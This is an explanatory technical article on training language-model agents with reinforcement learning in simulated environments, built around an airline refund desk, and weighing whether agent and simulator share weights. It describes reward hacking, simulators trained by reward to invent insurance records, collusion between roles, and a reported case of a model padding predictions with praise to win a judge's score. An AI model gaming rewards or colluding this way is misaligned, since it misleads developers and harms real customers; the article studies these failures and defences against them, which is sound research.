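# Risks when one language model acts as an agent and simulates its world

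## How an agent is trained in a world that a language model simulates

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or booking system and exchanging messages with people. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grading procedure scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

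Every attempt at a task needs an environment that responds to what the agent does. The environment can be a live website, a real terminal, or another language model that writes the text the website or terminal would have returned. Several groups built training systems around such a model in 2025 and 2026. Li, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to imitate the tools of a customer-service desk (*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, 2025). Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to generate web pages and new tasks to attempt on them (*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, 2025). The Qwen Team trained a model to imitate seven types of environment, including terminals and Android phones (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026).

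### A refund desk as the running example

The example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents at a fictional shop and a fictional airline. The airline's agent can look up a reservation, cancel it or issue a travel certificate, and it must follow a written policy. Any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. After 24 hours a business-class customer may still cancel, but an economy customer needs travel insurance that covers the reason. The booking software does not enforce these rules, so the agent has to check that the customer qualifies before cancelling.

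Suppose a customer bought an economy ticket four days ago without insurance and wants a refund because her plans have changed. The agent should look up the reservation, confirm the purchase date and the lack of insurance, and refuse the refund.

In τ-bench, a language model plays only the customer. The booking system is Python code running on a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The grader compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. In the running example, language models also play the booking system and the grader, so the purchase date exists only as text that a model has written.

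### The training loop

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, write the loop in a compact notation. A task starts with an instruction x and a list of tools. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, meaning everything that has passed so far. It produces an action aₜ, either a tool call or a message, and the environment returns an observation oₜ, such as a reservation record or the customer's reply. Both join the history, and the next step begins:

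aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ)

oₜ ~ P( · | hₜ, aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here π is the policy, the probability distribution over next actions that the agent's weights θ define. P is the environment's dynamics, ~ means "sampled from", and ⊕ means "with this appended". P depends on an underlying state, such as the full reservation database, which the agent learns about only through observations. One complete run (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ) is called a rollout. A reward function assigns each finished rollout a number R, and training aims to find the weights that maximize the expected reward J(θ) = E[R].

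The policy update follows a gradient, which Chen and colleagues give in its standard form:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Âₜ ]

The advantage Âₜ measures how much better an action turned out than the alternatives. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), estimates the advantage by running the same task several times, subtracting the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if the agent attempts the refund task four times, correctly declines twice (reward 1) and wrongly cancels twice (reward 0), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each action in the two good rollouts then gets an advantage of +1, and each action in the two bad ones gets −1. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, their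 differences from the mean are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. This happens when the agent always or never solves a task, so much of the work on task generation aims for tasks that it solves some of the time.

No term in this update refers to the real airline. If a simulator replaces P and a grading model replaces R, the algorithm runs exactly as before, maximising the grades given to simulated events. Whether the agent also improves at the real desk depends on how well the simulator and grader match reality in the situations the agent reaches, and training keeps changing which situations it reaches.

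### Four jobs for a language model

A language model can hold four jobs in this loop.

The agent, or policy, chooses the actions. The simulator, which many papers call a language world model, writes what the environment or the user returns after each action. The judge scores the agent's work, often to supply the training reward. The proposer sets the tasks, and when there is a proposer, the agent is often called the solver. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assigns the last three roles to the environment, which generates tasks, returns observations and evaluates the results.

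Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning*, fill all three with a single eight-billion-parameter model under different prompts. Carried over to the refund desk, one iteration of their method runs as follows:

1. The proposer receives a handful of tool descriptions and a difficulty level. It writes a customer persona, the customer's goal, an opening message, and the tool calls it expects a good agent to make.
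2. The agent receives the tool descriptions and the opening message, but neither the goal nor the expected calls.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator writes a result. When the agent writes to the customer, the simulator writes the reply. The conversation ends when the simulated customer returns an empty message or the exchange reaches a length limit.
4. The judge reads the whole rollout together with the goal and the expected calls, and returns −1, 0 or 1.
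5. GRPO updates the agent. If the batch's average reward exceeds 0.5 the next tasks get harder, and if it falls below 0 they get easier.

The tools in this loop never run, because the system needs only their names and parameters. The prompt for writing tool results also includes the customer's goal, which a real booking system would never have.

Simulating tools and simulating users are different problems, although *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats both as a model that maps a state and an action to text describing what follows. A booking system's database fixes the one correct answer to a lookup, so a simulated booking system can get a fact wrong. A customer could reasonably reply in many ways, so a simulated customer is more likely to be unrepresentative, for example too patient or too forthcoming.

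Li and colleagues give an example of the factual kind. The agent requests a customer's profile, which the simulator does not have. The simulator's reasoning includes the points that the reference conversation contains no such call and that it must construct a plausible answer. It then generates an email address, a street in New York, a date of birth, a credit card and a membership level of "regular". Most of these details are harmless, but under the τ-bench policy, membership level helps determine whether a passenger on a cancelled flight may receive a compensation certificate. An invented membership level can therefore determine what the agent should do.

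The proposer can also be trained. In *GenEnv* (2025), it writes tasks in response to the agent's recent performance and receives its own reward when those tasks hit a target difficulty.

### Why developers simulate

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts. Xu and colleagues trained for 470 steps with 64 rollouts a step, or about 30,000 conversations of up to 30 turns each. An airline could not let a half-trained agent hold that many conversations with real passengers, and it would have good reasons to keep passenger records out of the training run.

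Chen and colleagues list the general obstacles to training agents in real environments. Each step is slow and expensive, few tasks are available, and every parallel run often needs its own virtual machine or container. Some actions, such as deleting an item on a live website, cannot be undone, and most sites have no reliable way to reset. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) adds that in a real environment an agent sees only the outcome of the action it took, whereas in simulation it can try the alternatives before committing to one.

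The Qwen Team put less weight on cost than on the range of systems a simulator can cover and how precisely developers can control it. A simulator can stand in for proprietary systems that have no public version, and a developer can change its behavior with a one-sentence instruction. One of the team's prompts describes a computer with 2 GB of free disk space and specifies that an installation should download normally and then fail while unpacking. The same technique could give the refund desk a customer who lies about having insurance, or a booking system that times out halfway through a cancellation. Developers might wait a long time for enough of these cases to occur naturally.

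The main alternative to a language-model simulator is a coded replica, such as τ-bench's database. *EnvScaler* (2026), which generates such replicas automatically, objects that language-model simulators are prone to hallucination and inconsistency and lack persistent state. Tang and colleagues answer that coded environments require an elaborate pipeline to build and don't change afterwards, so they may be too easy for a strong agent or too hard for a weak one.

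They also argue that a simulator need only be reasonable and consistent, not accurate. When an agent is learning to use a weather service, it hardly matters whether Seattle really had light rain that day, as long as the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the answer correctly. The argument works when the correct behaviour is the same whatever value the simulator invents, which seems true of the weather but not of the refund. A false purchase date is also harmless if it stays the same, since the agent can still learn to apply the 24-hour rule to it. But if the date changes between lookups, or the simulator lets a forbidden change succeed, the agent learns rules the airline does not have.

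### Degrees of sharing

Any two of the four jobs may run on unrelated models, on the same weights, or on something in between. The table shows this range for the agent and the simulated booking system.

| Degree of sharing | Set-up at the refund desk | Effect of training on the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Different families | The two models come from different developers or model series | None |
| One family | A smaller and a larger model from one series | None |
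| Frozen copy | The booking system runs on a saved copy of the agent's starting weights | None; the two grow apart as the agent trains |
| Shared weights, trained in one role | One set of weights does both jobs, but only the agent's own actions enter the update | It changes as a side effect |
| Shared weights, trained in both roles | One set of weights does both jobs, and the booking system's replies enter the update too | It changes directly, towards replies that accompanied high reward |

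In the first three rows, the simulator is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change while the agent trains. Li and colleagues' work falls in the first row. They use o4-mini to write tool results and give agents from the Qwen series a reward of 0 or 1. Tang and colleagues' work falls in the next two rows because their simulator is always Qwen3-8B, while their agents include the smaller Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B itself.

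When roles share weights, only the prompt and the information in it separate them. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) still count two such roles as distinct agents if their prompts, memory or tools give them different objectives. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the extreme case, in which one model under three prompts serves as policy, environment and reward function. Xu and colleagues train one set of weights as both agent and simulator.

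A single label for a whole system can mislead, because some roles may share a model while others don't. The system of Xu and colleagues belongs in the last row for agent and simulator, but its language-model judge is a separate, larger model from the same Qwen3 family. Chen and colleagues keep the agent separate but use one model to simulate, assign rewards and propose tasks. That model is fine-tuned only to simulate, so any change in how it writes tasks is a side effect, as in the fourth row. It therefore helps to check agent and simulator, agent and judge, and simulator and judge separately.

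### What can go wrong

Fidelity is how closely simulated observations and state changes match those of the real environment. *EnvSimBench* (2026) scores observations and state changes separately because a simulator can return the right message but get the underlying record wrong. At the refund desk, for example, a low-fidelity simulator might report a booking as cancelled and then list it as active two turns later.

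Model exploitation occurs when training reinforces a policy because of an error in the simulator. If the simulated system tends to find an insurance record whenever the agent asks twice, asking twice raises the reward in training but doesn't help at the real desk. Reward hacking is the broader term for raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. For example, an agent might end every conversation by saying that it followed the rules, if the judge gives credit for that.

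Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, which matters when the grader and the agent are the same model. Collusion occurs when two roles, with or without intent, produce or accept errors that raise both their training scores. For example, the simulator supplies a false insurance record, the agent grants the refund, and both earn the reward. Self-play, in which one model both sets tasks and attempts them, can also degrade until the tasks are trivial, malformed or all alike.

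The general remedy is grounding, which means tying a simulator, judge or task to something outside the model, such as executed code, recorded data or real users. The sim-to-real gap is the difference that remains between results in simulation and results with the real environment or real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) isolates one part of this gap on τ-bench by replacing the simulated customers with humans and leaving the agent and the reward function unchanged.

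## Deciding whether the agent and the simulator may share weights

Using one set of weights for the agent and its simulator saves the memory a second model would need, and may help the agent learn about its environment. The risk is that training on reward also changes the simulator's output. Whether it does depends on which tokens are included in the training update.

### How reward reaches the simulator

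The probability of a rollout τ is the product of the probabilities of everything in it:

p(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Training follows the gradient of the expected reward, E[R(τ) ∇ log p(τ)]. The logarithm turns the product p(τ) into a sum with a term for each action and each observation. If the simulator is frozen, P does not depend on the weights θ, so the observation terms have zero gradient. The remaining action terms give the policy gradient from earlier, which uses the advantage Â in place of R.

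Now suppose the same weights write the observations, and the observations enter the update too. P becomes P_θ and the gradient gains a term:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ] + E[ Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log P_θ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) ]

We call these the action term and the observation term. The observation term makes simulated replies from above-average rollouts more probable, just as the action term does for actions. It does not compare a reply with what the real system would have returned. Xu and colleagues' method contains both terms, because every action and every simulated reply is assigned the reward of its rollout. The method subtracts a separate average reward for each role, which adjusts the size of the updates but adds no information about the real environment.

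Suppose the agent looks up the uninsured customer's reservation in each of four rollouts. In two, the simulator correctly reports no insurance, and the agent refuses the refund. In the other two, the simulator invents a valid insurance record, and the agent grants the refund. A judge that gives credit only when the customer gets what she asked for and the agent follows the policy will score the refusals 0 and the refunds 1. The mean is 0.5, so the invented records get an advantage of +0.5 and the accurate ones get −0.5. The lookup appears equally often with each advantage, so its updates roughly cancel. The agent learns almost nothing about looking up reservations, while the simulator becomes more likely to report insurance.

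None of this requires shared weights. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) derives the same observation term for a simulator with its own network, and deliberately adds it. A developer can also share the weights and leave the simulated replies out of the update. Developers therefore need to decide separately whether the roles share weights and whether reward trains the simulator.

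### The refund desk in numbers

Suppose that checking eligibility first leads to the right outcome for 60% of real customers, while refunding at once does so for 30%. The extra step of checking reduces the reward by 0.05. In the simulator, the success rates start at 60% for checking first and 50% for refunding at once.

| | Check eligibility first | Refund at once |
|---|---|---|
| Real value | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.30 |
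| Simulated value at the start | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Simulated value after reward has pushed both rates to 100% | 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 1.00 |

The simulator flatters the immediate refund from the start, but it ranks the two actions correctly, and an agent trained against a frozen copy would learn to check. To see what happens when reward also trains the simulator, let q be the share of conversations in which the agent checks first, and let c and r be the simulated success rates of checking and refunding. The expected reward is

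J = q(c − 0.05) + (1 − q)r

The action term changes q, and the slope of J in q is c − 0.05 − r, which starts at +0.05. The observation term changes c and r, and the slopes of J in them are q and 1 − q. Neither of these two slopes is ever negative, so nothing in the objective stops the simulated rates c and r from rising to 100%. If the agent starts by checking half the time, both slopes are 0.5, ten times the initial slope in q for training the agent to check.

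The ranking flips because success rates have a ceiling. Adding 20 points to both rates would not change the ranking, but as both approach 100%, the difference between them disappears and only the penalty for checking separates the two actions. The agent then learns to refund immediately. Its simulated score rises from 0.55 to 1.00, while its real score falls from 0.55 to 0.30.

This outcome isn't inevitable. If the agent already checks almost every time, 1 − q is tiny, so the simulated success of immediate refunds barely changes. What earns the reward also matters a great deal. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by writing their own search results, and rewarded them for matching a known correct answer. False search results seldom lead to the right answer, so that reward somewhat favors accurate simulation. At the refund desk, however, the judge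 scores only simulated events, so a false insurance record can earn full marks.

### What predicting the environment can teach the agent

The argument for sharing weights is that a model that can predict what a cancellation will do should be better at deciding whether to cancel. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with observations from environments that were actually run. An agent was trained by reinforcement learning, with a second loss for predicting the observation that followed each action. Both losses used the same weights and the same rollouts. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the second loss improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 70.0% to 77.9%. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 77.6% to 80.6%, and from 90.8% to 91.8% with a stronger training algorithm. The second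 loss seems to help less when the agent already does well without it.

Unlike the observation term, their prediction loss uses text that the environment really returned as its target, so a false observation cannot become a target by earning reward. The results therefore support sharing weights between acting and predicting real observations, but they provide little evidence about a model that learns from observations it generated itself. The evidence for sharing weights in that case is thinner. Xu and colleagues trained without any real observations and found that one shared model beat separate models for the two roles by 1.2 points on a customer-service benchmark.

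### A theorem in favour of sharing

A different argument is that training on one role can limit cheating in another. If a change to the shared weights helps the agent cheat but makes the model worse at another role, training on that other role should counteract the change.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They trained one model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language that planning software can solve. An Actor writes the translation, a Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed on it, and an Editor uses the solver's error messages to repair failed translations. The three share about 95% of their parameters. The worry is that the model could hack this setup by quietly weakening the goal in its translation, so that the solver finds a plan for an easier problem.

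Let J_A be the Actor's objective and C the expected correctness of its translations. The theorem defines a hacking gradient, the part of the Actor's gradient that correctness does not explain:

g = ∇J_A − a∇C, with a > 0

For a change Δθ of length one, the hacking gain is g · Δθ. The best such change points along g, so the maximum gain is the length of g within the directions the Actor may move. The length of a random vector with d independent components grows as √d, which gives

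separate models: expected maximum gain of order σ√P_A

shared backbone: expected maximum gain of at most order σ√h

Here P_A is the number of parameters in a separate Actor, h is the number in the Actor's private part of a shared model, and σ is the typical size of one component of g. Each private part of Zhang and colleagues' model holds about 1.67% of its parameters. The formula therefore gives a reduction of √(1/0.0167), or nearly eightfold, compared with a separate Actor as large as the whole model.

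The result rests on four assumptions:

- The changes are small enough for the gradient to describe their effect.
- The hacking gradient is random and equally strong in every direction.
- The Judge's and Editor's gradients together cover every direction in the shared backbone, so any change there affects at least one of them.
- A hacking change counts only if it leaves the Judge and the Editor unaffected.

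If an ungrounded simulator that earns the agent's reward replaces the Judge and Editor, the coverage assumption might still hold, since the simulator writes a lot of text and its gradients probably reach most of the backbone. But a gradient can reach a direction without opposing movement along it. The Judge's gradients oppose hacking because its loss compares its prediction with a real solver's verdict, and the simulator has no such loss. A change that makes the simulator invent insurance records and the agent accept them raises the objective of both.

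The fourth assumption excludes those changes from the count because they affect the simulator. If they are included, the two roles can use the whole backbone together, and the maximum gain again grows with the square root of the full parameter count. The randomness assumption also looks doubtful, because the observation term pushes consistently towards favourable replies. So we can't rely on the theorem for protection in this setting.

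This result becomes more relevant if the simulator also trains on recorded transitions from the real booking system, because inventing an insurance record then increases a training loss. Zhang and colleagues give a version for incomplete coverage, in which the other roles do not cover k backbone directions and the bound becomes σ√(h + k). Situations missing from the recordings would add to k.

Their experiments don't settle the question. On block-stacking problems with scrambled names, the shared model solved 71.0% and three separate seven-billion-parameter models solved none. The paper describes this result as consistent with the theorem. But a separate Actor that had learned to hack should often satisfy the solver with unfaithful translations. This one never learned to satisfy the solver at all, and the shared model's Actor also scored zero when trained alone. The evidence for the Judge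 is stronger. Without it, 33.3% of the translations that the solver accepted were unfaithful to the original problem, compared with 6.4% with it. This supports adding a grounded role but doesn't show whether that role has to share weights.

### Ways to keep reward out of the simulator, and their costs

**Freezing the simulator** removes the observation term and prevents the agent's updates from changing the simulator. In the refund example, freezing preserves the correct ranking, but it would also preserve a wrong ranking if the simulator started with one.

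Giving the simulator separate weights can greatly reduce the agent's accuracy. When Fan and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model supply the search results, training collapsed after about 100 steps. Average accuracy was 21.9% instead of 35.2% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and 22.4% instead of 43.1% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Freezing alone may not explain this, because an untuned copy of the agent may be a poor search engine. *ZeroSearch* (2025) successfully trains agents against a separate model first fine-tuned to imitate a search engine. Running that simulator for about 64,000 queries cost $17.70 to $35.40 in computing, depending on its size, compared with $586.70 for Google searches.

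A frozen simulator also becomes less reliable as the agent changes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes this problem in robotics, where a frozen simulator fails most often in the states that an updated policy visits. To address this, one system in the survey also trains the simulator on the new policy's rollouts. At the refund desk, if the agent learned to ask unusual questions, a frozen simulator would have to simulate conversations that its developers never checked.

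A developer can keep the shared weights and block the reward gradient by masking the simulator's tokens, so that they count as context but contribute nothing to the loss. This takes almost no extra computation. *Search-R1* (2025) masked text from a real search engine and reported more stable training and better results. In *ZeroSearch*, masking raised average accuracy from 34.53% to 36.07%. Neither case tests the observation term directly, because the agent's weights did not generate the masked text.

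Fan and colleagues' experiments do test it, since their model writes its own search results. Masking improved accuracy when the reward came from known answers. When the reward was instead for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers, three of four models scored higher without the mask. Two of those unmasked models then did slightly worse with real search results than with their own, falling from 56.1% to 54.5% and from 43.5% to 42.9%. The same two starting models, trained with the mask and known answers, gained six to seven points from real search. The reward and the training questions also differed between these runs, so the mask is only one possible cause. Still, one would expect this pattern if unmasked training fitted the models to their own simulator.

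Even with masking, the action term changes the weights that the simulator runs on, so the simulator can drift even though it receives no reward of its own. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) avoids this in a smaller, non-language system by giving the policy its own parameters on top of a shared model and letting losses from imagined rollouts update only the policy's parameters. A language-model equivalent would train the agent through a small set of added weights and leave the backbone fixed. The agent would then have less capacity to learn, and nothing it learned would improve the simulator.

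**Adding a loss on real transitions** can pull the simulator back towards recorded outcomes, which allows the observation term to stay. How well this works depends on how the two terms are weighted. Suppose that for each action the simulator maximises w times its simulated success rate plus the average log-likelihood of real outcomes. With w = 1, the simulated rates settle at √0.6 ≈ 77% for checking and √0.3 ≈ 55% for refunding. Both are above the real rates of 60% and 30%, but checking still scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.55. With w = 10, the simulated rates settle at about 96% and 93%, and refunding scores higher, at 0.93 to 0.91.

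Mete and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in video games and control tasks. They use a reward weight of 0.0001, and a weight of 0.1 badly hurt performance on a pole-balancing task. With the small weight, their average score across 26 Atari games rose from 97% to 153% of the human level, although two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of the gain. They want an optimistic simulator because it leads the agent to try promising actions in the real game, and the results then correct the simulator. An agent that trains only in simulation never gets this correction.

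In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) instead apply the correction to the reward, subtracting a penalty for transitions that are more likely in the simulator than in reality. The penalty is based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If both simulated success rates had reached 100%, a successful check would carry a penalty of −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and a successful immediate refund −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20, so checking would again score higher. They prove that the corrected objective never overstates the logarithm of the real return. The proof needs the true transition probabilities, which they estimate with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones, so the guarantee holds only if that classifier is optimal.

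Both approaches need real data that covers the right actions, and developers often use simulation to avoid collecting real data. Mete and colleagues point out that fitting a simulator to an agent's own experience identifies the environment's behavior only under the actions that agent takes. If every recorded conversation comes from staff who check eligibility first, the recordings contain no evidence about immediate refunds. Training on reward can then push the simulated success rate of immediate refunds to 100%, because no data counteracts it.

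Real observations also contain details that nobody could predict, such as booking references. Lu and colleagues found that much of the gradient from the standard prediction loss comes from these details. When the model gives a token a probability of 1%, the gradient is 0.99 under the standard loss and about 0.01 under their replacement. They also train only on observations that follow uncertain actions, and reduce the weight of the prediction loss as the agent's reward rises. *Model What Matters* (2026) selects which parts of each observation to learn from based on what the agent did next.

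**Separate weights.** *ObsSpec* (2026) gives the simulator its own parameters and trains both models on the same rollouts. Reward updates only the agent, and actual observations alone update the simulator. The simulator can therefore keep learning from new situations the agent reaches without being rewarded for predictions that favor the agent. This requires a real environment running throughout training, plus memory and computation for a second model. The agent also loses any benefit of learning to predict with its own weights. Some methods query the separate model before each action, so it must remain part of the deployed agent, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) notes. Separate weights offer no protection if the simulator's loss includes the agent's reward, because reward then still trains the observation predictions, only in the second model.

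## Training one model in both roles

Developers have trained a single set of weights for both roles in two ways. In the first, the agent acts on observations that the same model has just written, as in Fan and colleagues' SSRL and Xu and colleagues' EnvACE. In the second, the model trains by predicting observations from an environment that actually ran. Examples are a warm-up experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the RWML method of *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), and the co-training of Lu and colleagues.

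| Recipe | What the model writes as the environment | What trains that text | What ties it to reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (SSRL) | Search results, from memory | Nothing directly; only the final answer earns reward | Known answers |
| Xu and colleagues (EnvACE) | Tool results | A judge's score for the whole rollout | Tool formats, and reference results if the prompt includes them |
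| *Qwen-AgentWorld* (warm-up) | Predictions of recorded observations | A judge's comparison with the recording, plus coded checks | Recordings from seven types of environment |
| Yu and colleagues (RWML) | Predictions of what followed the agent's own actions | Similarity to the real observation | The agent's earlier runs in the environment |
| Lu and colleagues (co-training) | The same kind of predictions, made during task training | A prediction loss | The agent's current runs in the environment |

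All five recipes improved agents on real benchmarks. There is much less evidence on whether the simulated text became more accurate, and most of it comes from the recipes that use real observations.

### Answering searches from memory

Fan and colleagues prompt the model to reason, write a search query, write the results the search should return, and repeat until it can answer. The model generates the whole sequence in one pass, without a search engine. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 in the required format and 0.9 in the wrong format. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if the format is right and 0 if it isn't. The training questions come from two public datasets with known answers. The standard recipe masks the self-written results in the training loss.

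In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen3 model without this training reached a wrong answer by relying on search results it had written itself. Asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*, the model wrote results that credited two war films to Andrzej Munk, searched for Munk's mother, and answered "Elżbieta Munk". The correct answer is Małgorzata Braunek. Rewarding answers that match the known ones discourages false results like these, but a model that has already memorized the answer can write a false passage and still receive the full reward.

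After training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model using only its memory averaged 43.1% on six sets of questions. The best ZeroSearch model of that size, trained with a separate simulator and tested with Google, averaged 41.5%. Training was also more than five times faster than with ZeroSearch.

Fan and colleagues then replaced the self-written results with real ones, without further training:

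| Model | Self-written results | Up to three real searches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 35.2% | 41.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 43.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.2% | 47.9% |

The larger Qwen model gained almost 18 points, so its own search results must have lacked a lot of useful information. After training on them, it could still write useful queries and read the answers. This fits Tang and colleagues' argument that a model can learn a procedure from an inaccurate simulator when the correct procedure doesn't depend on the facts.

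Of the four models, the larger Llama scored highest with search results it wrote itself and was the only one to score lower with real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that it struggles because real results differ from those it writes. Limiting it to one real search raised its score to 41.6%, still below its score from memory. A developer who compared these models only in simulation would have picked the one that transferred worst to real search.

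The recipe also depends on facts that the model read during pretraining. Without the recipe's training, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered 87.2% of the questions in one dataset correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Picking out the correct attempt was much harder, and taking the most common answer helped only marginally as the number of attempts grew. Training against known answers helps a model retrieve facts that it has stored but doesn't reliably produce. No pretrained model has stored when a particular customer bought a ticket, so SSRL's results are weak evidence of how well a model can simulate a booking system.

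The previous section described models that trained to agree with their own majority answers and then did slightly worse with real search. Real search also lowered scores on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. The three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 6.2% from memory and 4.1% with real search, and the Qwen model of the same size fell from 3.9% to 1.4%. These models tended to pick a candidate answer and then check it, usually with a single query. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on internal knowledge and adapt poorly to real environments.

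### Rewarding the model's own tool results

EnvACE extends self-simulation to tools whose results the model cannot have memorised. After each tool call, the model switches to a second prompt and writes the tool's result, a step Xu and colleagues call world rehearsal. It then continues as the agent. A separate judge scores the whole rollout, and both kinds of output receive that score.

Some outside information enters through the prompt. The rehearsal prompt that Xu and colleagues publish with their test-time procedure lists the available tools and their required arguments. It tells the model to return an error if a call is malformed, names a tool that doesn't exist or omits a required argument. Otherwise, the model should reuse the reference result for a similar call if the prompt includes one, or generate a reasonable result if it doesn't. At the refund desk, these instructions would help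 catch a lookup that lacks a reservation number. The prompt would establish whether the customer has insurance only if the developer supplied that record.

The training algorithm compares each output only with outputs in the same role. For a given task, let G_r be all the outputs that the model wrote in role r, across every rollout. The baseline for that role is the average reward attached to those outputs, and the advantage is the difference from it:

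μ_r = (1/|G_r|) Σ R

A = R − μ_r

The two baselines can differ because rollouts vary in length, and longer ones contribute more outputs to the average. Suppose the agent handles the uninsured customer four times. In two rollouts, the model invents an insurance record, and each conversation ends after three actions and two tool results, with a reward of 1. In the other two, the model correctly reports that the customer has no insurance, the customer argues, and each conversation takes six actions and five tool results, with a reward of 0.

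The baseline is 6/18 ≈ 0.33 for actions and 4/14 ≈ 0.29 for tool results. Each tool result in the short rollouts, including the invented record, therefore gets an advantage of +0.71, and each one in the accurate rollouts gets −0.29. A single baseline for both roles would have given +0.69 and −0.31. Separate baselines stop one role's outputs from shifting the other's average, but they don't reward truth, because R and μ_r both come from the judge's scores.

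Xu and colleagues tested the method on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom help desk. All four results are for eight-billion-parameter models:

| Training | τ²-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 31.2% |
| Rehearsal with separate policies for the two roles | 35.5% |
| Rehearsal with shared weights | 36.7% |

Most of the improvement over standard training, 4.3 of the 5.5 points, doesn't require shared weights. Xu and colleagues attribute the other 1.2 points to knowledge that passes from rehearsing to acting. That difference is small, and they average four runs without reporting the spread. The same trained model scored 31.4% in a single run with more random sampling. They also don't specify what supplied the tool results in the standard run, so it is unclear how much of the 4.3 points came from training the simulated results and how much from a change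 in their source.

Xu and colleagues do not measure the accuracy of the rehearsed replies, either in the paper or in its appendices. They infer from the task scores that the model has internalised how its environment works. But the scores could also have risen because the agent learned to make valid tool calls, which it can learn from a simulator that gets most facts wrong. Results on FinMCP-Bench, a benchmark of financial tools, fit this explanation fairly well. The agent's tool precision, the share of its calls that were appropriate, rose from 39.5% to 54.0%. Its recall, the share of required calls it made, fell slightly from 43.2% to 41.2%.

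The agent was still competitive with agents trained by methods that need more resources. It averaged 32.9% across τ²-Bench and two other tool-use benchmarks, compared with 31.9% for an agent trained in EnvScaler's coded environments and 28.5% for the untrained model. An agent trained with Li and colleagues' separate simulator did better on τ²-Bench, at 38.5%, but scored only 19.8% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where the untrained model scored 44.0%. Self-simulation can evidently produce a useful agent with broader skills than some alternatives, but a developer who also wants to reuse the trained model as a simulator can take very little assurance from these scores.

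### Predicting what real environments returned

The other recipes give the model a real observation to match. In the warm-up experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict observations from recorded runs. The model reads the history and the latest action, reasons about them, and writes one observation without making any tool calls. A judge scores the prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the reward combines this score with coded checks at a ratio of nine to one.

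The Qwen Team then tested the model as an agent without further training. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repairs, it rose from 64.5% to 67.9%. On BFCL, which tests function calling, it rose from 62.3% to 71.3%, although the warm-up included no function-calling data. These results compare the model before and after warm-up, so they don't separate the effect of better prediction from other effects of the extra training.

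A model can still hack its reward when its predictions are scored against real observations. During the Qwen Team's training, the model learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. The team then required exact matches for content with only one correct value, such as the contents of a file. The coded checks also helped, because praise cannot change their result.

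Yu and colleagues replaced the judge with a simpler measure of similarity. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times in the benchmark environment.
2. The developer splits these runs into single steps, each with a history, an action and the observation that followed, and discards most of the steps that are easy to predict.
3. The model reasons about each remaining action and predicts the observation.
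4. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together, compares the prediction with the real observation. The prediction earns 1 if the distance is below a threshold and 0 otherwise.

For tool results on τ²-Bench, the reward instead depends on how much the wording overlaps with the real result, because embeddings can fail to reflect a missing or incorrect field.

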